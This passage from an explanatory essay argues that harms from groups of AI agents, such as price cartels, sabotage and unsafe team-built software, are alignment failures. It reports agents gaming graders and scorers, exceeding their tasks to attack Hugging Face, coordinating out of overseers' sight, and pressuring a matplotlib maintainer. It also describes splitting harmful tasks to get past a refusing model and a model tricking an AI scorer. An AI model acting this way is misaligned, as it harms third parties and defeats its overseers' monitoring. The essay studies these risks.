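By these standards, El and Zou provide reasonable evidence of the first kind, and their models also had instructions to be truthful. But the new products and candidates came from the same tasks as the training data, so the results don't show that the models became less truthful in general. *CONSCIENTIA* provides less evidence, since the Red agents' role required them to manipulate from the beginning. Differences between commercial models in Vending-Bench can't supply the missing evidence, because developers change many parts of training between releases.

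A better comparison uses saved versions of one model from before and after RL. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught each version the preferences of its grader and of some other authority, then tested which it followed. Later versions of OpenAI's o3 followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. RL therefore doesn't seem to have this effect on every model, and nobody has yet published such a comparison for agents trained against one another in games.

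## Why researchers treat this as an alignment problem

Economists could study the cartels, engineers the sabotaged servers and game designers the broken promises. The case for treating all of them as failures of alignment rests on five premises:

1. Agents adopt harmful strategies that nobody asked for.
2. Tests of a single agent don't predict what a group will do.
3. An agent can harm other people by serving its own user well.
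4. More capable models aren't reliably more restrained.
5. Companies are deploying agents faster than anyone is learning to oversee groups of them.

If all five hold, developers can't make agents safe by testing them one at a time and waiting for better models. The argument assumes that an aligned agent must also avoid unacceptable harm to others. Without that requirement, a seller's agent that joins a profitable cartel would count as aligned.

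### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in groups of AI agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | Do people want cooperation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | The same | Yes | Two cars swerve into each other's path |
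| **Conflict** | Different, with some overlap | Yes | Agents sabotage one another on a shared server |
| **Collusion** | Usually competing | No | Sellers agree on a minimum price |

To demonstrate miscoordination between driving agents, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as drivers do in the US, and another to pull over to the left, following the Indian convention. The two agents failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Either convention works if everyone follows it, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed the problem.

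The categories matter because the remedies differ. Better communication should help agents that miscoordinate, but it makes collusion easier.

### Harm that nobody asked for

Many of the experiments on pricing, bargaining and deception support the first premise, but sceptics can object that researchers built games in which the harmful move earned the most points. This objection is weaker for two cases from 2026, because nobody had designed the harmful move.

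In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. It intended each agent to work alone, and it had included some impossible tasks by mistake. METR, an outside evaluation group, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

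Most of the agents were trying to learn how the benchmark scored their work so that they could cheat. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found this motive in 97. They didn't need the attack to cheat, because they already had answers that would have passed, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few considered alerting a human, but none did. Ethical concerns occasionally changed what agents did. In one case, an agent asked the group whether it could email a real researcher for access to data, another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first complied.

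The agents also cooperated more than purely selfish players would. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results would help the others, and METR noticed no free-riding. This would count as admirable in a public goods game, but here it was collusion as Hammond and colleagues define it, which includes unwanted cooperation between agents that aren't competing.

The incident has limits as evidence. Anderson notes that OpenAI had switched off monitoring for these tests and used models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks, so a product with its normal safeguards might behave differently. The investigators also had to rely on AI models, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts.

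The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind experiment on how a large group of agents collaborates. The 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical conjectures under an explicit rule against cheating. They could send messages and study one another's accepted proofs in a shared library.

In the first hour, the agents solved 37 problems with valid proofs. Then one agent found a flaw in the grading software and used it to get a false proof accepted. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to the library, where other agents found the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes, the group had used it to get false proofs accepted for the other 34 problems.

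Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 14 exploited the flaw, nine from the start and five after first refusing. The other 24 resisted by warning others, refusing to take part or complaining to the organisers, though nobody had asked them to police the group. The remaining 62 agents never noticed the cheating. At least one agent suspected it was being tested, which may have affected its behaviour.

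In a payoff game, researchers list the possible moves, decide what each one earns and intend the agents to interact. In both of these cases, the agents found the harmful moves themselves, and the agents at OpenAI weren't supposed to interact at all. The attack on Hugging Face also harmed a real company. But neither case has a Nash equilibrium to compare the behaviour with, or a second version that changes one condition. The cases are therefore good evidence that agents can behave this way unprompted, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

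A quarter of DeepMind's agents resisted, while none of OpenAI's tried to alert anyone. DeepMind's agents believed they had a way to reach the organisers, and some of OpenAI's wrote that they had none. That may explain the difference, but the models and tasks also differed. Anderson also points out that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents who found it weren't a fair sample.

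### What tests of single agents miss

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at reaching business goals and worse at following ethical standards. Agents working on a narrow part of a task tended to overlook constraints that applied to the whole task.

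*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' two goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

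Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, but a limit of $1,000 allows treatment for only 14 patients, or half the cases at best. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the software's decisions reveal how its builders weighed lives against money.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model with the same goals. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points the teams' safety scores fell below those of a single agent.

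| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. A developer would therefore have learned little about its sepsis team from testing the model alone, or even from testing a team on the news task. The safety target in the news task was impossible to meet, whatever the page views, because the software had to recommend 50 articles and only 45 of the 90 test articles were genuine. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because single agents and teams faced the same target.

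Teams are less safe than single agents at some tasks, but not all. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams did clearly worse on ethics than a single agent and Opus 4.7 teams sometimes did, but the other models showed smaller gaps.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also act. Each programmer had one part of the software to write. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the finished system less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did. Some agents ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job.

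Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it, suggesting that these three behaviours explain 84% of the gap. However, the labels could be biased towards the expected pattern because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support each label with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours helped explain the gap consistently only for Opus 4.7.

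Changing the team's rules gives better evidence about causes, because the researchers controlled which teams had which rule.

| Rule | What it changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Group chat** | All nine agents could message one another | Helped some models in the sepsis task, unreliable overall |
| **Review** | Another agent had to approve each part | Unreliable, even when reviewers had to look for safety problems |
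| **Shared responsibility** | Every programmer had to fix any safety problem they saw | Didn't close the sepsis gap |
| **Safety document** | The manager wrote down safety requirements before dividing the work | Modest and inconsistent help |
| **Safety lead** | One programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it | Often effective, but uneven across models |
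| **Lead and document** | Both of the above | The most reliable |

Making one agent responsible worked better than making all of them responsible. The lead had both a duty and the power to change other agents' work, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. The document didn't lead to more testing, but seems to have worked by making programmers more cautious in their own parts. Even the combination closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task, and all the models came from one company.

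People can also deliberately exploit the gap between single agents and groups. Hammond and colleagues describe how researchers divided harmful programming tasks between a capable model that refused dangerous requests and a weaker one that didn't. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43%. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used a similar method, splitting an espionage campaign into harmless-looking jobs for separate Claude agents.

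### Loyal agents and other people

The third premise needs the least evidence, because it follows from people wanting different things. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. The assistant serves its user perfectly, but other diners can't book and the restaurants lose business. If every assistant did the same, no user would be better off, and perfect loyalty to each user would make the problem worse.

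*AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026) observes that research on misaligned agents has mostly focused on risks to the companies that deploy them. The paper instead studies agents that protect a company's interests at the expense of the law or human well-being.

An agent can harm someone who has no connection with its owner. Anthropic (2026) describes a real case in which an autonomous agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

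Deciding which harms an agent should avoid is difficult. An agent that avoided all harm to third parties couldn't compete, because even legitimate competition, such as cutting prices, harms rivals. Lying to suppliers and fixing prices are fairly clear cases of harms to avoid because they already violate the law and ordinary business ethics. It is much less clear whether an agent should avoid taking most of the surplus from a weaker negotiator. Developers have to decide which harms to rule out, and some of their paying customers will disagree with their choices.

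### Capability and restraint

Hammond and colleagues expect better models to solve much of the miscoordination problem, since agents that communicate and reason well can agree on a plan. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' goals. A more capable agent may just pursue the same goal more effectively.

The record so far is mixed. Claude Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce on the shared server, often after first using force, while participation in vending-machine cartels rose and fell from one release to the next. The sepsis and news tasks show no consistent trend. These results are enough to reject the idea that greater capability brings restraint by itself, but they don't establish that more capable models generally behave worse.

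What a developer trains a model to do may matter more. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced the lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena to training for business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, which still joined some cartels, so Anderson's statement that the behaviours then disappeared overstates the change. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to one another in the Hugging Face attack.

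These are the companies' own explanations, and neither is supported by a published comparison in which only the training in question differs. If they are right, they strengthen the case for calling this an alignment problem, because the behaviour would come from what developers reward.

### Deployment and oversight

The fifth premise is the hardest to test because it compares two rates that nobody has measured. Fisher (2025) reports that pricing agents based on language models are becoming more popular because they are cheaper and easier to obtain than other kinds.

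There is better evidence that oversight of groups is poor. Anderson points to the lack of multi-agent tests in system cards and to research showing that monitors miss harmful tasks divided among several agents when they read one agent's record at a time. OpenAI erased an earlier message board without detecting it, and its agents later set up another. The UK AI Security Institute found copies of Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. At DeepMind, agents reported the cheating as it happened, but nobody was reading their complaints.

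AI monitors would help with the volume of text, but agents may try to manipulate them. Hammond and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on documents that described how to trick language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly. Although nobody had told it to use the methods in the documents, it tried to trick the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another model, and in none when told that the scorer was a person.

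Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its frontier development to strengthen safeguards, and that more than 100 companies signed a letter about AI-powered cyberattacks. The companies responded after the attack, which is consistent with the premise that deployment is ahead of oversight but doesn't show that the gap is growing.

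### "The agents did what they were told"

This objection is correct for simple games such as the one-round prisoner's dilemma, but much less convincing elsewhere. DeepMind's agents had explicit instructions not to cheat, and OpenAI's often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One of DeepMind's agents decided that the threat of punishment "now appears to be a bluff" after it saw others cheat without consequences. Some agents may have thought they were only role-playing, but their actions can still do damage if they are wrong about that.

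The sepsis teams raise a different problem for the objection. Each programmer agent kept to its assigned part, which is usually what a developer wants, since an agent that rewrites others' work can also do harm. But the patients were worse off because the agents followed narrow instructions too closely. So even where the objection is true, it may explain how the failure happened without excusing it.

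### "The fault lies in the incentives"

DeepMind's rules gave each problem permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, so an honest agent lost its chance at a problem as soon as another agent cheated on it. Giving credit for every valid proof would have removed the race. OpenAI's agents mostly began looking for ways to cheat after getting impossible tasks, so better tasks might have prevented much of this. In pricing experiments, enforcement worked better than written bans.

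Still, incentives alone don't determine what agents do. DeepMind's 100 agents ran on the same model under the same rules, and some cheated while others tried to stop them. DeepMind's researchers argue that fixing each flaw in the grading software becomes a contest against faster, more persistent exploiters. They compare the shared library to a common pasture or fishery, and cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities can protect such resources with shared rules and penalties that increase with each offence.

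A developer can train its own model to show restraint but can't change the models that rivals deploy, and a restrained agent may lose out to a ruthless one. A market with unscrupulous participants needs rules that work whatever model they use. The objection therefore refutes the view that training is enough, but not the claim that alignment is part of the problem.

### One ability with good and bad uses

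Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* argues that agents which learned to coordinate in cooperative experiments could use the same skill to collude in a competitive market, for example by dividing up customers instead of work. Training a model to avoid collusion might therefore make it worse at working with others.

Anderson describes a trade-off in how agents are trained. Agents trained always to cooperate may abandon their own task for one that a group gives them. Agents trained to compete may exploit others, and agents trained to resist exploitation may hold on to their goals so firmly that they become harder for people to correct.

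Cutting off communication between agents can also make cheating harder to detect. In DeepMind's experiment, other agents learned the trick from the shared library, but the library also allowed honest agents to discover the fraud, and they used messages to warn others. The Next Web concludes that removing the channels would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. It would probably have slowed the spread of the cheating, though.

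The two uses differ in who loses by them. A good employee works closely with colleagues and still refuses to fix prices with a competitor, so the ability to cooperate can be combined with judgement about when to use it. Agents can show this judgement too, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it repeatedly considered collusion and rejected it. To test whether training can produce this judgement without side effects, researchers could train a model to refuse to join cartels, then check whether it had become worse at sharing a computing budget or booking patients.

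This concern is more pressing because some safety methods use one AI system to check another. These methods depend on both systems cooperating with people and not hiding each other's misbehaviour.

### Why competition law struggles with tacit collusion

The remaining objection is that society already has a remedy for cartels. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against them, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Two petrol stations break this law if they agree on a price by telephone, but not if they keep prices high just by watching each other's signs. Linklaters' *Agentic AI* describes the line between such parallel pricing and unlawful signalling as traditionally difficult for enforcers to draw.

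Courts look for an agreement for practical reasons. Matching prices prove little, since competition can produce them too. A court that found tacit collusion would also need a remedy, and it could hardly order a shop to ignore publicly visible prices.

Investigators of collusion normally look for evidence of a meeting, a message or a shared intention. Agents that behaved as they did in the silent pricing experiments would leave none. The same problem arises with simpler programs. Schwartz (2026) argues that programs that copy competitors' prices can reliably collude by accident, and that even expanded readings of antitrust law don't cover them.

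Other lawyers think existing law goes further. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that algorithmic tacit collusion already counts as a "tacit agreement" when it depends on an inefficient mechanism that a court could practicably remove. On this view, a court could ban the mechanism without proof of shared intent, and without banning public price information or useful pricing software. The Capitol Forum's *New Technologies, Old Assumptions* also argues that tacit agreements to fix prices are illegal in principle, but that rising standards of proof have made them hard to establish. In January 2026, Mondaq's *Antitrust authorities rethink coordination for the digital age* noted that no case had yet tested decisions made by AI agents.

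Explicit deals are easier to address because agents put them in writing, as they did with the $2.15 price floor in Vending-Bench. In *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, Hovenkamp points out that the Sherman Act requires an agreement but doesn't specify who must make it. Mondaq's *Old crime new code* reports a US Justice Department official's view that software's logs and records make collusion easier to detect.

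Rivals that use the same software may fall under the law on hub-and-spoke cartels, in which a central party makes a separate deal with each competitor. Prosecutors generally still have to prove that the competitors also agreed among themselves (the "rim"). It isn't clear that two shops have done so just by buying the same language model.

California has extended its competition law to "common pricing algorithms". Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* explains that this covers any method used by two or more persons that uses competitors' data to influence prices, whether or not the data are public. Two shops whose agents run on the same model might fit that definition, but shops with different models fit it less easily. The ban also depends on a conspiracy or coercion, so it is still necessary to look beyond the prices.

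Even if courts adopted the broadest reading of competition law, it would not cover sabotage on a shared server or a sepsis team that lets patients die to save money. Where the law does apply, it gives firms a reason to want agents that don't collude, but developers still have to work out how to build them.

### Who answers for an agent

An agent can't pay a fine or go to prison, so responsibility has to fall on a person or company. The firm that deploys the agent is the obvious candidate, since it chose the goal and keeps the profit. Holding the firm responsible is simple when it asked for high prices or ignored signs of a cartel, but harder when it made an ordinary request for profit, because small changes in wording can shift an agent's prices in ways the firm couldn't foresee.

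The developer is better placed to find and change a tendency that appears across many markets, but may know nothing about a particular shop's prompt, rivals or customers. Hammond and colleagues consider accountability for harms caused by AI agents to be underdeveloped, and warn that responsibility becomes harder to trace when different agents contribute to the same harm.

If firms were held responsible for any agreement their agents made, courts wouldn't have to look for a human intention, and firms would have a reason to pay for well-behaved models and check what their agents write to competitors. This rule would do less about tacit collusion, where there may be no agreement to hold anyone responsible for. For those cases, regulators might require developers to test models against one another in simulated markets before sale, or require firms to monitor their own margins. Either requirement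 would make a specific party responsible for looking for the problem, which the law on agreements currently doesn't do when agents raise prices without communicating.
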